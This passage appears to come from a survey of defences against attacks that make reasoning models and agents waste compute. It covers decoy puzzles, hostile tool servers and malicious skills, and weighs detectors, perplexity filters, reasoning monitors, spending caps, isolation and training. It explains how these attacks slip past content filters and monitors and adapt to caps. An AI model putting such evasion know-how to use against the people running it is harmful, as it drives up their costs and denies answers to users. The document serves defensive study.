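The first check usually scans incoming text for harmful content or planted instructions. Kumar and colleagues tested a generic OverThink decoy on three detectors, Lakera, GA Guard, and Llama Guard (an open model from Meta), and none flagged it.

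Llama Guard's miss is unsurprising because it sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, and a textbook exercise about rewards is safe. The misses by the other two are more informative, because the decoy does contain a planted instruction. But that instruction only asks for a calculation and a trivial change to the answer, without the odd strings or forbidden requests that give typical attacks away. Kumar and colleagues think a purpose-built detector could flag a puzzle that doesn't belong on the page around it.

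Liu and colleagues tested a similar method. They asked GPT-4o whether a prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning, and combined its answer with a perplexity filter.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter looks for unnatural wording. A language model reads the text and calculates how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. If the *N* tokens have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), the perplexity is

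exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A perplexity of 13 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has high perplexity, so the filter blocks any text above a threshold.

Perplexity filters can miss fluent padding because its perplexity is low. Zhou and colleagues used three small models to measure the perplexity of the user's query and the first tool response, and kept the higher of the two. They set each model's threshold at the highest perplexity of any normal tool description, which gave thresholds between 39 and 94. OverThink-style decoys scored 15 to 19, and the researchers' own tool-server attack scored 11 to 15. These thresholds were lenient, but a stricter one would have to drop below 15 to catch the tool-server attack reliably, and it would then also block all honest text with higher perplexity than the attack.

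The next table shows the results of Liu and colleagues' combined check on prompts for Qwen3-32B. They also had GPT-4o judge the first 2,000 tokens of each response. AutoDoS is an earlier attack that builds very long prompts, and the ReasoningBomb prompts come from the version with a 512-token limit.

| Prompts | Average output tokens | Flagged at input | Flagged from output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
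| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| OverThink | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The check caught every Engorgio prompt, but those prompts produced less output than a factual question, so blocking them saved nothing. It missed nine in ten OverThink prompts, even though the question given to GPT-4o was almost exactly the right one for detecting them.

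The detector flagged ReasoningBomb prompts about as often as real competition problems. Sending a hard puzzle to a reasoning model is legitimate. ReasoningBomb is an attack because the sender has no use for the answer, and the prompt's text doesn't reveal that. The output judge also received only about a tenth of the average response. Waiting longer would give it more text to judge, but the provider would pay for the extra tokens.

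### Filtering and paraphrasing retrieved text

An application can remove whatever the user's question doesn't need, without deciding whether the document is hostile. It can split the document into chunks and keep the most relevant ones, or have a language model pick out the relevant passages. It can also have a model paraphrase the document, in the hope that this disrupts the decoy but keeps the facts.

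Kumar and colleagues tried a GPT-4o filter and a paraphraser on stories from MuSR. In describing this test, they don't name the model that answered the questions. In the table, "on topic" is their score for how closely the answers stick to the user's question.

| Defence | Decoy | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,174 | 544 | 60% | 100% |
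| None | Generic | 1,520 | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 378 | 3,034 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Woven | 418 | 454 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 348 | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Woven | 668 | 820 | 40% | 100% |

The accuracy figures are too noisy to support firm conclusions. Without a defence, accuracy was 60% on the clean stories and 100% with the decoy. A decoy is very unlikely to help a model answer the questions correctly, so a gap of 40 points can probably arise by chance. Kumar and colleagues used five samples per dataset when they compared types of attack, and the accuracies in this table are all multiples of 10%, which is what ten answers per row would produce. If the questions were murder mysteries with two suspects, like the example in the paper, guessing would score about 50%.

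Kumar and colleagues also give two different accuracies for the woven decoy after filtering, 30% in their table and 40% in their text. They describe the loss in the text as roughly half, and half of 60% is 30%, so the table is probably right. The two figures differ by one answer out of ten.

The token counts are more informative, and they contradict the paper's statement that the filter is effective at removing decoys. With the generic decoy, the model still used 3,034 reasoning tokens after filtering, and all its answers were about the decoy. The decoy had added 346 tokens to the story, and the filter left 378 tokens in total, about enough for the decoy and the question, so GPT-4o seems to have kept the decoy and removed the story. The filter reads the same untrusted text as the model it is supposed to protect, and a generic decoy claims that nobody can use the rest of the page without solving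 it. A filter told to keep whatever is relevant may therefore keep the decoy.

Paraphrasing worked much better on the generic decoy. Reasoning fell to 250 tokens, less than half the normal amount. The paraphrase was less than a third as long as the original story, so the paraphraser must have summarised it. Summarising removes the decoy puzzle, but it can also remove clues, which MuSR scatters through the whole story.

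A woven decoy is hard to remove because the page's key facts appear to depend on the puzzle's result, so deleting the passage can delete those facts too. To remove only the puzzle, a filter would have to separate a true statement from the false condition attached to it, which takes more than judging relevance.

The results weakly support this account. After filtering, the woven decoy no longer added reasoning, and accuracy was half its normal level. All the answers were still on topic, so a user would have had no obvious reason to distrust the wrong ones. After paraphrasing, the model used 820 reasoning tokens, which Kumar and colleagues call a substantial increase, though it is only 276 more than normal. They give no result for the woven decoy without a defence, so the table doesn't show how many tokens either defence saved.

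### Monitors that read the reasoning

A decoy that gets past the filters usually shows up in the model's reasoning, because the model works through the puzzle there. Kumar and colleagues suggest using a smaller model or simple rules to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, but they did not test this.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor in *Beyond Content Safety*. Each time the reasoning model finishes a paragraph, a second model reads the problem and all the reasoning so far. It checks the new paragraph for nine kinds of error, including misreading the question, going in circles and drifting from the goal. If it finds one, it stops the reasoning model.

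In one experiment, GPT-4o monitored two small open models on 100 common-sense questions with OverThink attacks. Without the monitor, the attack multiplied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning tokens by 3.39 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning's by 29.74. With it, the factors were 0.67 and 0.26. The models used fewer tokens than they normally need to answer the questions because the monitor cut them off. This saves the operator money, but the user may get no answer, so an attacker who wants the service to fail can still succeed.

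The factors also leave out the monitor's own work. It rereads the whole history at every step, so its input grows in the same way as an agent's. If a model writes 100 paragraphs of 50 tokens each, it generates 5,000 tokens, and the monitor reads

50 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 252,500

Caching would reduce the computation needed for most of those tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large monitor uses a lot of computing power and suggest training a small one instead.

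In a test for false alarms, the monitor flagged two of 193 correct solutions to maths problems (1.04%). With so few alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.7%. The monitor in this test was Gemini 3 Flash, but the one that stopped the attacks was GPT-4o, so the paper doesn't show that a single monitor can both stop attacks and raise few false alarms. Testing only correct solutions also makes the monitor look less disruptive than it would be in use, because it is supposed to stop the model at any error, including an ordinary mistake that the model might have corrected a paragraph later.

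The type of error doesn't reliably reveal an attack either. When human annotators labelled 200 pieces of reasoning produced under OverThink, 74.5% of the errors were misreadings of the question and 25% were drift from the goal. Drift almost never appeared in ordinary maths reasoning, but misreadings made up 13% of the errors in one of the ordinary maths sets.

Some attacks can also slow the monitor. In one case, Phi-4-mini-reasoning got stuck in a loop without starting a new paragraph, so the monitor had to read the whole loop as one step. The response took 50 seconds with the monitor and 42 without it. The paper's summary describes the monitor as robust against attackers who adapt to it, but the discussion leaves that question for further research.

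Other detectors use the model's internal signals instead of its text. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents RADAR, which uses the model's attention to the prompt and to its own output to detect uncontrolled reasoning and intervene. It also evaluates whether useful reflection survives the intervention. Only someone who runs the model can use this kind of detector. The same is largely true of trace monitors when the provider hides the reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives trace monitors less text to analyse.

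### Monitors that read a whole tool run

A monitor can read an agent's every tool call and reply as well as its final answer. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor. The first was the agent's own model, prompted to consider whether its behaviour looked suspicious enough to abort. The second was a safety model, either Qwen-Guard-3 or Llama-Guard-3, which read the full record of the run and judged it safe or unsafe.

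All three monitors often flagged OverThink-style decoys, but each caught the tool-server attack in fewer than 3% of cases. Zhou and colleagues explain that a decoy is visibly unrelated to the task, while their server presents its wasteful steps as part of the tool's procedure. A safety model that looks for harmful content finds none to flag, because the only harm is the cost.

The results for decoys seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose decoy got past Llama Guard. But Zhou and colleagues used a newer version of Llama Guard and gave it the whole run, including the model's work on the puzzle. They also put the decoy in the user's question rather than in a retrieved document. Any of these differences could make a decoy easier to detect, so Zhou and colleagues' detection rates may not apply to a puzzle hidden in a web page.

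### Measuring effort instead of wording

If the only harm is the extra computation, a monitor can measure that directly. It would estimate how much computation a task of this kind usually takes and raise an alarm when a request uses far more. Zhou and colleagues call for baselines of this sort. Wang and colleagues, whose genetic algorithm evolves broken maths problems, propose watching logs for abnormal rounds of reasoning and unusually frequent use of words such as "but" and "maybe". Neither group tested its proposal.

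A request's token count has to be compared with those of similar tasks. On Qwen3-32B, an average OverThink prompt took 2,556 tokens and an average competition problem took 12,662, so a single alarm at 5,000 tokens would flag the competition problems and miss most of the OverThink prompts. A separate baseline for each kind of task works better. With o1, an alarm at ten times the baseline would catch the 46-fold increase on SQuAD but miss the sixfold increase on the murder mysteries. The right multiple depends on how much token use varies among legitimate requests within each kind of task.

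The monitor should also classify the task using only the user's question. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the retrieved text could make an easy task look like one that needs a large budget.

Wasted reasoning is harder to define than unusual reasoning. *ROM* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal state during generation and predicts when the model has begun to overthink. The detector's training data labels everything up to the first correct solution as efficient and everything after it as overthinking. This suits a model that keeps rechecking a finished answer. But when a model solves a decoy before answering the user, the wasted work comes before the first correct solution, so it counts as efficient. The detector is typical of the field. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that most methods for shortening reasoning aim to save money on ordinary requests, and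 that few deal with attackers.

A later study, *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), did test cost-based checks against attacks on agents. The program that runs the agent performs these checks just before it feeds a tool's result back to the model. They track prompt size, how quickly the context is growing, how much opportunity there is for further repeated calls, and the total spent so far. Rewording a tool's messages to look harmless doesn't change any of these quantities.

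The researchers replayed 41 attacks under three settings, and the checks contained every attack each time. But a recorded attack can't react to a new check as a live attacker could. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that spread the growth over several tools, start small and expand once monitoring has relaxed, or increase the load while trying to stay below the suspected limit. Staying below a limit still restricts how much damage the attacker can do in one run. This is an advantage over detectors that read wording, because an attack that fools a text filter can use as much compute as the system allows.

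In their main tests, no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents, while 51 of 69 attacked sessions cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive reached $3.40. A simple alarm at 10 cents would have caught 74% of those attacks with no false alarms. But spending more than 10 cents was evidently routine in another test, with 24 workflows on Mistral Small 4, where a fixed limit of 10 cents let the agent complete only 13. A rule that allowed more spending as the task progressed let it complete 22.

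Such a rule needs evidence of progress that the attacker can't fake. Zhou and colleagues' hostile server sends progress notices at each step, and Xu and colleagues used false progress reports, among other texts, to keep agents running.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 normal requests, so less than 9% of its alarms would be correct.

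The detector would have to flag fewer than one normal request in 1,000 to get as many true alarms as false ones. Even with no false alarms in the test, a tester would need about 3,000 normal requests to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The 193 maths solutions in *Beyond Content Safety* are far too few to show this.

The ratio of true to false alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one request in ten is an attack, as in Liu and colleagues' server simulation, the same detector raises about ten true alarms for each false one. An operator might therefore leave a detector off normally and switch it on when costs or queues rise without explanation.

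If the service stops every flagged request, 999 users in the first example lose their answers. In exchange, the operator avoids 95 slowdown attacks, most of which would still have ended in a correct answer. If each attack adds 7,000 tokens, the operator saves at most 665,000 tokens, or about $9 at the January 2026 price of GPT-5.2. The tool-server attack on agents adds $1.32 per task, so blocking 95 of those would save about $125.

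## Spending limits, isolation and training

A service can limit the damage from padding without detecting it. It can cap how much computation a request may use, keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that plans its work, or restrict who may supply tools. It can also use a model trained to stay on its task. Most of these defences don't depend on the wording of the attack, so an attacker gains little by rephrasing it.

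### Token caps and tool-call limits

Zhou and colleagues tested their hostile tool server against a cap on the tokens an agent may use in one session and a cap on its tool calls. Both caps limited the worst-case cost, but the attack still often succeeded with most models, even under tight limits. It used as much of the allowance as possible while the agent still completed the task.

The success rate understates how useful the caps are, because an attack counts as successful if the wasteful exchange takes place and the user still gets a correct answer, however many tokens it wastes. In the uncapped tests, attacked tasks averaged at least 57,000 output tokens for every model, while normal tasks averaged fewer than 1,300. A session cap of 10,000 tokens would have cut the average attacked task's output by more than 80% without affecting a typical normal task.

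Limiting tool calls alone is less effective. Each response in those tests could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so five calls could still produce 81,920 tokens, about as many as Llama-3.3-70B used under attack with no limit.

An agent also needs a cumulative limit that covers both input and output tokens. In the OpenClaw tests by Dong and Lu, nearly all the growth was in input tokens, and an output cap of 10,000 tokens would not have stopped any run in the main results. The limit should preferably be set in money, because cached input costs so much less than output.

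Any fixed limit will also stop some legitimate work. Gu and colleagues warn that a budget set in advance can cut off reasoning on hard problems, and recommend budgets that adapt to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 output tokens on the competition maths problems in the ReasoningBomb tests, so a cap of 4,000 would have made it useless for those problems.

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants text to make an agent open a page the attacker controls. The page contains a laborious problem and standing instructions that keep the agent's later reasoning long. The attack increased reasoning tokens up to tenfold in shopping, email and operating-system agents, with accuracy close to normal. The paper also describes how an attacker might respond to a cap on each step, by adding less work per step and spreading it over more steps. A limit on the whole task would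 stop this, but it would have to be high enough for the longest legitimate tasks.

### What happens at the cap

A cap on reasoning tokens limits the cost of a padding attack, but it can also make the model fail the task. Suppose a question needs 600 reasoning tokens and a decoy on a retrieved page adds 6,600. Without a cap, the model uses 7,200 tokens and answers correctly. With a cap of 4,000, a model that works on the decoy first runs out of tokens before it reaches the user's question.

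The operator then has several options, which the table compares for this example. It leaves out the tokens in the visible answer.

| Response to the cap | Reasoning tokens | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 7,200 | A correct answer, late |
| Stop outright | 4,000 | Nothing |
| Force an answer from the reasoning so far | 4,000 | An answer with no reasoning about the question behind it |
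| Retry once with the same page | 8,000 | Probably nothing |
| Retry once without the page | 4,600 | An answer that lacks the page's facts |

Retrying with the same page after a request hits the cap is the worst choice, because it costs more than having no cap at all. A program that treats the failure as a temporary error will retry this way.

Forcing an answer works best when the question is easy. The page is still in the context, so a model can often pick out a date or a name without much reasoning, but it is more likely to get a murder mystery wrong. Forcing an answer also requires control over the reasoning. Someone who runs the model can insert the marker that ends the reasoning, but a developer who uses a hosted model may have to send a second request at a lower effort setting.

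Retrying without the page usually makes the most sense if another source has the same facts. If the cap is smaller than the number of tokens the decoy adds, retrying uses fewer tokens than letting the model finish the decoy. A lower cap saves more. With a cap of 1,200 tokens, the failed attempt and the retry would use 1,800 tokens in total, but more requests without decoys would also reach the cap and lose their sources.

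With agents, the retry also has to remove the attacker's page from the history. In *OTora*, the planted instructions keep working after the agent leaves that page, because the agent rereads its history before each step. The agent may therefore continue to reason at length on other sites if the old text remains.

Li and colleagues count an early failure as a success for the defence because their attacker wants the agent to keep running up costs, though a user who wanted the task done may disagree. An attacker who only wants to block the task needs just enough padding to reach the cap, so a low cap makes this attack easier.

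Li and colleagues also suggest softer limits, at which an agent switches to a shorter plan or asks the user whether to continue. Asking works well when someone is present, but a scheduled task would have to wait until someone noticed the question, so the user would face a delay instead of the extra cost.

### Choosing the effort before reading the page

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) groups methods for ending reasoning by when the decision is made. Routing uses the question to choose a reasoning mode before the model starts. A fixed budget sets the amount of reasoning in advance, and early exit determines whether to stop while the model is reasoning.

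If the router also reads the retrieved text, an attacker can make an easy question look difficult. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the effort from trusted text alone, such as the user's question. In the dishwasher example, the router would receive only the request to find out which of two machines a page recommends, and would set the effort to low. The model would read the page after that, so the stranger's puzzle couldn't raise the setting.

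But a low effort setting did not protect o1, which still averaged 4,940 reasoning tokens with a decoy in the text, about six times as many as it used at high effort without one. The setting influences how much the model tends to reason but doesn't impose a maximum, so an operator also needs a hard cap. The router's estimate could set that cap too, lower for simple questions and higher for difficult ones.

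A router that receives only the question can also misjudge how much reasoning a request needs. "Who is the murderer?" is as short as a request for a date, but o1 normally used about eight times as many reasoning tokens on the murder mysteries as on the SQuAD questions. The difficulty was in the story, which the router wouldn't have received. An application that handles one kind of document can set its token budget from past requests, but for a general assistant, past requests are a less reliable guide.

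A smaller reasoning budget may also make a model easier to hijack. When Wu and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a small budget, it ignored far fewer planted instructions. An operator who cuts the budget to save money might therefore get more answers that follow the attacker's instructions.

### Instructions to be brief

*CODE* tested simpler ways to shorten reasoning under attack. The researchers added an instruction to the prompt to be concise, use at most five words per reasoning step, or stay below a stated number of tokens. They also tried a filter that scores retrieved passages for trustworthiness. The table gives the amplification factors on HotpotQA when the documents include the researchers' contradictory passage.

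| Model | No defence | Be concise | Five words per step | Token budget | Passage filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

These one-line instructions greatly reduced token use. On Qwen-Plus, the five-word instruction cut the average from about 55,700 reasoning tokens to about 6,600. But every model still used at least twice its normal number of tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 used more than eight times its normal number with any of the three instructions. Stating a token budget does not enforce it, and this was the least effective instruction on four of the five models.

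The researchers don't give results for clean documents with the same instructions. The instructions would probably shorten ordinary reasoning too, so part of the saving may be unrelated to the attack. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the planted passage contained the correct answer. With the filter, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 75% to 64%, perhaps because the filter sometimes removed the passage.

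### Stopping early

An early-exit rule ends a model's reasoning when more seems unnecessary. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tested a common version without an attacker. The rule extracts the model's current answer after each step and ends the reasoning if the answer has not changed for a set number of steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, and waiting for two cut it to 5.1.

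Although reasoning was shorter, the rate of harmful overthinking, in which a model moves away from a correct answer, rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and to 14.1% with the two-step rule. This may be because a model allowed to continue sometimes returns to the correct answer, and the rule can stop it before it does.

A rule like this might still work well against some decoys. If the user's question is easy, the model can probably answer it correctly at any point while it works on the puzzle, so the extracted answer would stay the same and the rule would end the reasoning long before the puzzle was finished. On a hard question, the model might keep giving a wrong first guess for enough steps to trigger the rule. These predictions need testing, because a decoy could also interfere with extracting the answer.

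There is more direct evidence for RADAR, the detector from *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, although its tests did not include planted decoys. RADAR checks the model's attention when the text reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 tokens and so on, and estimates whether the response is heading for a loop or endless reconsideration. If its confidence is high enough, it shifts the model's attention towards the pattern seen in normal reasoning so that the model can finish by itself.

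On questions with a missing premise, RADAR's estimated probability that the reasoning would go wrong passed 50% after an average of 450 tokens, whereas repetition began after about 4,450. Across five open models and several attacks, the correction lowered the share of responses that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. The share fell most for two older DeepSeek models, by 16 percentage points each, and least for Qwen3.6-27B, by 2.4 points. Average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, so the correction does not seem to harm normal reasoning.

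RADAR might not react to a decoy puzzle. In its training examples, reasoning is labelled normal if the model moves steadily towards a definite answer, with at most a few useful corrections. A model that solves the decoy efficiently and then answers the user fits that description.

Common safeguards in agents have a similar gap. Li and colleagues explain that most of these safeguards respond to wrong actions, refusals or departures from the goal, so they don't detect an agent that takes the right actions after far too much reasoning.

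### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Developers can split an agent's work between two models. A planner receives only the user's request and writes the steps. A reader, which has no tools, processes each untrusted page and returns a small piece of information in a fixed format.

For the dishwasher question, the plan might be to fetch the page, ask the reader which machine the page recommends, and report the reply. A program accepts the reply only if it is one of the two product names. The puzzle can still waste the reader's tokens, but it can't add steps to the plan. Its text also never enters the planner's context, so the planner doesn't process it again on every turn.

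The separation also makes caps less damaging. If an agent consults five pages and each page's reader may use 2,000 reasoning tokens, the readers can use at most 10,000 in total. When a decoy exhausts one reader's allowance, the agent loses that page but can still answer from the other four. If a single model had read all five pages under one cap, the same decoy could have left the user with no answer.

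Many tasks don't fit such a fixed plan. An agent repairing software has to read an error message before it can choose its next step, and a research agent follows links it finds. If the planner is allowed to change its plan after each page, an attacker can again influence the number of steps. If the reader is allowed to return free text, it can pass the decoy on. In either case, the developer has to fall back on an overall limit.

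Restricting which sites an agent may open is a simpler form of isolation. It blocks the attack in *OTora*, which relies on the agent opening the attacker's own page to read the long problem. Li and colleagues host the problem there because agents often shorten or summarise ordinary web pages, which can break up long planted text. On a shopping agent running GPT-3.5-Turbo, finding text that sent the agent to the page cost about $10 and worked 57% of the time. An approved list wouldn't stop the comment under the dishwasher review if the review site is on it. Truncating pages wouldn't reliably remove the comment either, because the decoy used in the largest OverThink tests added only about 330 tokens.

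### Checking tools and skills

Isolation helps less with a malicious skill, because the agent treats the skill's text as part of its own instructions. Dong and Lu point out that existing defences enforce boundaries between instructions and data or check individual tool calls. In their attack, each call looks like one step of a verification procedure. Many real services require several steps, so the agent has no clear sign that this procedure is useless.

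A person or program that reviews skills before publication can read the accompanying code and see that it requires long text it never uses. The reviewer can also run the skill on ordinary requests and compare its token use with that of similar skills. In the OpenClaw tests, however, the attack less than tripled DeepSeek V4 Flash's input, so a reviewer could easily mistake the malicious skill for one that is merely inefficient.

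Reviewing new skills in a public registry covers only one of the attack routes that Dong and Lu describe. Users would also need to fix the versions of the packages that legitimate skills depend on, and review each update for tampering. Developers can require a person to approve every installation, so that planted text alone can't make the agent install a skill. None of these measures stops an attacker with access to the computer from putting a skill directly into the agent's folder.

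A remote tool server is harder to check because its operator can change the replies after the review. The account holder can instead keep a running total of spending on each tool and skill, and suspend any that suddenly costs much more. Dong and Lu call for such cumulative controls but leave tests of automatic cut-offs to future work.

### Quotas and fair scheduling

A provider can protect other customers by limiting how much each account uses. The limit has to count tokens or computing time, because a few requests can require a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues kept the web version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning for 654 seconds with a single short prompt.

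A scheduler can divide a server's time equally among the accounts waiting for it. An attacker with 10 of 100 waiting accounts then gets at most 10% of the time, however long each response runs. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, which had no such scheduling, hostile prompts made up 10% of the requests and took 64.3% of the computing time. The attacker can get a larger share by opening more accounts, which costs more with paid subscriptions than with free ones.

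Giving each account an equal share works poorly against padding on a web page, because the extra work comes from the accounts of innocent people. A scheduler can keep one victim's long request from delaying everyone else, but the victim still waits and uses up their own quota. If the page is popular, thousands of accounts may run long requests at once without any of them exceeding its share.

Schedulers can also account for how much computation a request is expected to need. Gu and colleagues describe PD³F, which orders incoming requests by a score called the Resource Index and ends excessive responses early. It increased the capacity available under hostile load by up to 500% across six models. Gu and colleagues caution that controls on reasoning length still need direct tests against adaptive attacks such as OverThink and ReasoningBomb.

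Liu and colleagues propose that a provider keep a database of prompts that have caused long reasoning and reuse the stored computations when a similar prompt arrives. The prompts from their 128-token version are very similar, so many would match. But the saving they describe comes from not reading the prompt again, and these prompts are so short that they make up less than 1% of the tokens. The database would save much more if a match led the provider to lower the cap or reuse an earlier answer.

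### Training models to ignore distractors

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, from a team at Amazon, describes training four small open models to stay on their own task. The team inserted distractor tasks into ordinary prompts and collected responses from three stronger models. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged which responses were correct and which had been distracted, then reviewed the selection together with people.

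The first stage of training used about 5,100 good responses, which the models learned to imitate. The second used 1,500 pairs, each with a good response and a distracted one to the same prompt. Let *P* be the probability that the model in training gives a response, and *P*₀ the probability before this stage. The training increases

ln(*P*(good) / *P*₀(good)) − ln(*P*(distracted) / *P*₀(distracted))

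so the good response becomes more likely relative to the distracted one. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after both stages.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | IFEval | BFCL V3 | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 57.8% | 28.3% → 76.0% | 37.1% → 46.8% | 31.5% → 51.1% | 5.8% → 57.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7% → 60.6% | 42.8% → 89.1% | 28.3% → 33.3% | 31.1% → 46.4% | 3.1% → 32.0% |
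| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2% → 55.1% | 37.5% → 79.3% | 14.4% → 18.7% | 20.4% → 23.8% | 2.4% → 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.2% → 39.0% | 77.9% → 81.7% | 16.7% → 56.6% | 19.9% → 22.6% | 5.2% → 3.2% |

Qwen3-8B gained 53 points on MMLU-Redux, the largest reliable gain for general knowledge, but distractors still left it 26 points below the 84.0% it scored without an attack. Nearly all the improvement came from imitation, which alone brought the score to 55.8%, while preference training alone left it at 4.9%. This may be because a model can satisfy the preference-training formula by making one distracted response rarer without making the good response much more likely.

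Gains were weaker on IFEval, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in general. That model's jump to 56.6% on IFEval is probably a misprint, because it would put the attacked model slightly above its score before training with no attack, and the imitation stage alone had brought it only to 18.5%. The tool-use gains of the two Qwen models may also be overstated, because their starting scores on BFCL V3 are lower than any the team reported for the same models with distractors in its main evaluation.

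Training that improves accuracy doesn't always reduce token use. On attacked MMLU-Redux prompts, Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 7,390 tokens after preference training alone, which barely changed its accuracy. After both training stages, it answered correctly more often, but its average rose to 12,141 tokens. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 2,842 to 2,181 in the same comparison. The table covers only attacked prompts, so it doesn't show whether the training affected how the models handle ordinary ones.

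It is unclear how these models would handle an unfamiliar attack. The training data and the tests used the same types of distractor and inserted them in the same way, as a marked block with an instruction that conflicted with the real task. A decoy woven into an article has neither a marked block nor an instruction to give a wrong answer. A useful test would leave one type of distractor out of training, then attack the model with that type and with decoys in retrieved pages and tool results.

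Wang and colleagues, who evolved broken maths problems, recommend training models on inconsistent inputs as a defence. Recognising a contradiction and saying so is useful to every user. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers train on prompts from ReasoningBomb, the attack tool they built. This is riskier because those prompts resemble genuine puzzles, and a model that learns to give up on them may also give up on difficult questions that someone wants answered.

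### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Effect on cost | Effect on accuracy | Effect on availability | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap, then stop | Sets a firm maximum | Cuts off hard honest tasks | Protects other users, but the affected user gets no answer | Account holder or provider |
| Tool-call limit | Limits turns but not their length | Long honest tasks may fail | Frees the system sooner | Whoever runs the agent |
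| Token cap, then retry without the source | Adds one normal request to the capped one | Loses that source's facts | The user gets an answer after a delay | Application's operator |
| Effort set from the trusted question | Lowers typical use, with no maximum | May be too low if the difficulty is in the document | Shortens delays somewhat | Application's operator |
| Instruction to be brief | Cut amplification by 20% to 88% in *CODE* | Mixed, and hard to judge from that test | Shortens delays but does not end the attack | Anyone who writes the prompt |
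| Attention correction (RADAR) | Reduces loops, but is untested on decoys | Little or no loss on ordinary questions | Over a quarter of attacked responses still looped | Whoever runs the model |
| Separate planner and reader | Keeps pages from adding steps to a fixed plan | Suits tasks with a predictable plan | A bad page costs one source instead of the whole answer | Agent's developer |
| Checks on tools and skills | Prevent the loss if they catch the attack | No direct effect | May delay or exclude honest tools | Registry or account holder |
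| Per-user quotas and fair scheduling | Limit the loss per account | No direct effect until a quota runs out | Protect other users more than the victim | Provider |
| Training against distractors | Lowered token use in one model and raised it in another | Large gains on some tasks, small ones on others | Untested | Model's developer |
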